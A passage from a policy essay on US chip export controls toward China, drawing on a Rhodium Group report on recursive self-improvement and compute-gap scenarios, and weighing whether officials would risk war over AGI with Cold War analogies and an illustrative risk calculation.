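Officials also disagree with one another about the stakes. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, describes a struggle over whether to enforce chip controls strictly or use them as leverage in negotiations. Much of the dispute concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. Rhodium considers this a matter of degree, since laboratories have used AI to write code for years. It thinks models that can build their successors without people are not yet possible but may be getting close.

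According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls believe the United States has limited time to use its advantage in computing power, and that fully self-improving AI could be months away. They also argue that the United States can slow down for safety only if China does too. Nvidia's Huang and others expect self-improvement to be another ordinary step in AI's development, and warn that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant.

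This policy debate does concern whether the race is decisive, but the people Rhodium names as taking the clearest positions are mostly from companies with their own interests. Nvidia makes money selling chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who use those chips. The argument about slowing down also means that supporting strict controls doesn't prove someone believes the stakes are decisive, because they might want controls mainly to reduce what the US would lose by pausing.

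The Megaspeed investigation is a good test of how urgent officials thought the problem was. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export control bureau. Although Bessent and others wanted the company blacklisted, the department left it off the list for months and added it only on November 23, after the scandal had broken. Some officials may have believed that every diverted chip brought the country closer to permanent defeat, but if so, they did not have enough power to get the company blacklisted sooner.

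Rhodium also estimated how the choice would affect the gap in computing power. In one scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the other, the government cuts off smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table gives the computing power in the United States as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use in 2030.

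| | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deal with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Enforcement matters far more if China struggles to make its own chips than if it succeeds. In 2027, before new Chinese factories could matter much, strict enforcement would raise the American advantage to 12 times, while under a deal it would peak at seven times. The benefit of enforcement therefore comes early and may not last, so enforcement is most valuable to someone who expects AI to become decisive very soon.

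Rhodium thought a muddle between the two scenarios was more likely than either one, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence. If the contest is long and reversible, a muddled policy is tolerable, and the next administration can correct its mistakes. But it would be close to the worst possible policy for a government sure that the race would be decided within a few years.

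### What does this imply about war?

If losing were irreversible, a government might consider using force to avoid it. None of the four documents, the commissions' reports or the November rule treats a rival's AGI as grounds for attack, and no other public US policy document is known to do so. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that states would sabotage one another's projects, but they were writing as private citizens.

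In September 2002, President George W. Bush published a security strategy that claimed a right to act against emerging threats before they had fully formed. He invaded Iraq six months later. No president has published anything like that about AI. This is fairly good evidence that the United States isn't trying to deter China by threatening its AI data centers, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it.

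The absence is much weaker evidence about secret plans. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s without announcing it, and historians learned the details from documents the government later declassified. Military planners prepare for many wars that nobody intends to start, so the Pentagon could have a plan for striking a Chinese data center even if no president believed in using it.

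Talk of a race is also poor evidence that officials would risk a war, because the way to win a race is to go faster. American leaders talked constantly about beating the Soviet Union to the moon, but they built rockets and did not bomb Soviet launch sites. The AI Action Plan likewise has "race" in its title, and it proposes faster permits for data centers, more exports and better training for electricians.

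To support an attack, an official would also need to believe that the rival was about to succeed, that its success would be permanent, that an attack could prevent it, and that the likely retaliation would be less bad than losing. The last of these is very hard to believe because China has nuclear weapons.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how confident an adviser would have to be that losing is permanent before she should support an attack. Suppose she is certain that China will reach AGI first unless the United States attacks. She thinks an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping China and a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, which she considers exactly as bad as permanent defeat. If there is a 10 percent chance that coming second is permanent, attacking reduces the risk of permanent defeat by five percentage points but adds 20 points to the risk of nuclear war, so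 she should oppose it. She would have to put the chance that coming second is permanent above 40 percent before an attack made sense, even though every assumption except the risk of war is generous to the case for attacking.

The administration sells H200s to China for a 25 percent tariff, which suggests it does not think the chance is anywhere near 40 percent in the next few years.

### Could a crisis change their minds?

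The answer to this calculation could also change quickly. If the adviser learned overnight that a Chinese AI was improving itself much faster than expected, she might raise her estimate from 10 percent to 60, even though no military facts had changed. Attacking would then reduce the risk of permanent defeat by 30 points, more than the 20-point risk of war. Beliefs that officials hold loosely in ordinary years, or express only in speeches, might seem obviously right to them in such a crisis.

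What officials say can matter more in a later crisis than when they first say it. In September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, which he did not expect it to do. When American spy planes photographed the missiles in October, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told him that they did not change the strategic balance. Kennedy remarked privately that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care. But he had said the opposite, and he risked nuclear war to get the missiles out. A president who has told voters for years that America must win the AI race might also find it hard to accept coming second, even if his advisers told him that the country would catch up.

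During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers could count the missiles in photographs. A crisis over AGI would probably begin with something less clear, such as a stolen document or an unexplained jump in the skill of Chinese hackers. Doubt might make a president more cautious about starting a war, but it could also frighten him because he would not know how much time he had left.

The CIA expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in 1949, and by the time US officials found out, an attack could no longer prevent the test. With AI, officials might get a false alarm while they still seemed to have time to act. The new official vocabulary would make this more dangerous, because an intelligence report that China had completed a "super intelligence" system could refer to a better chatbot or to a machine that outthinks every human, and a tired official might not check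 which one it meant.

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up for AI incidents could help with such a problem, because Chinese officials could use it to explain what a suspicious data center was doing. But the Americans would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and they couldn't verify it from satellite photographs of the cooling towers.
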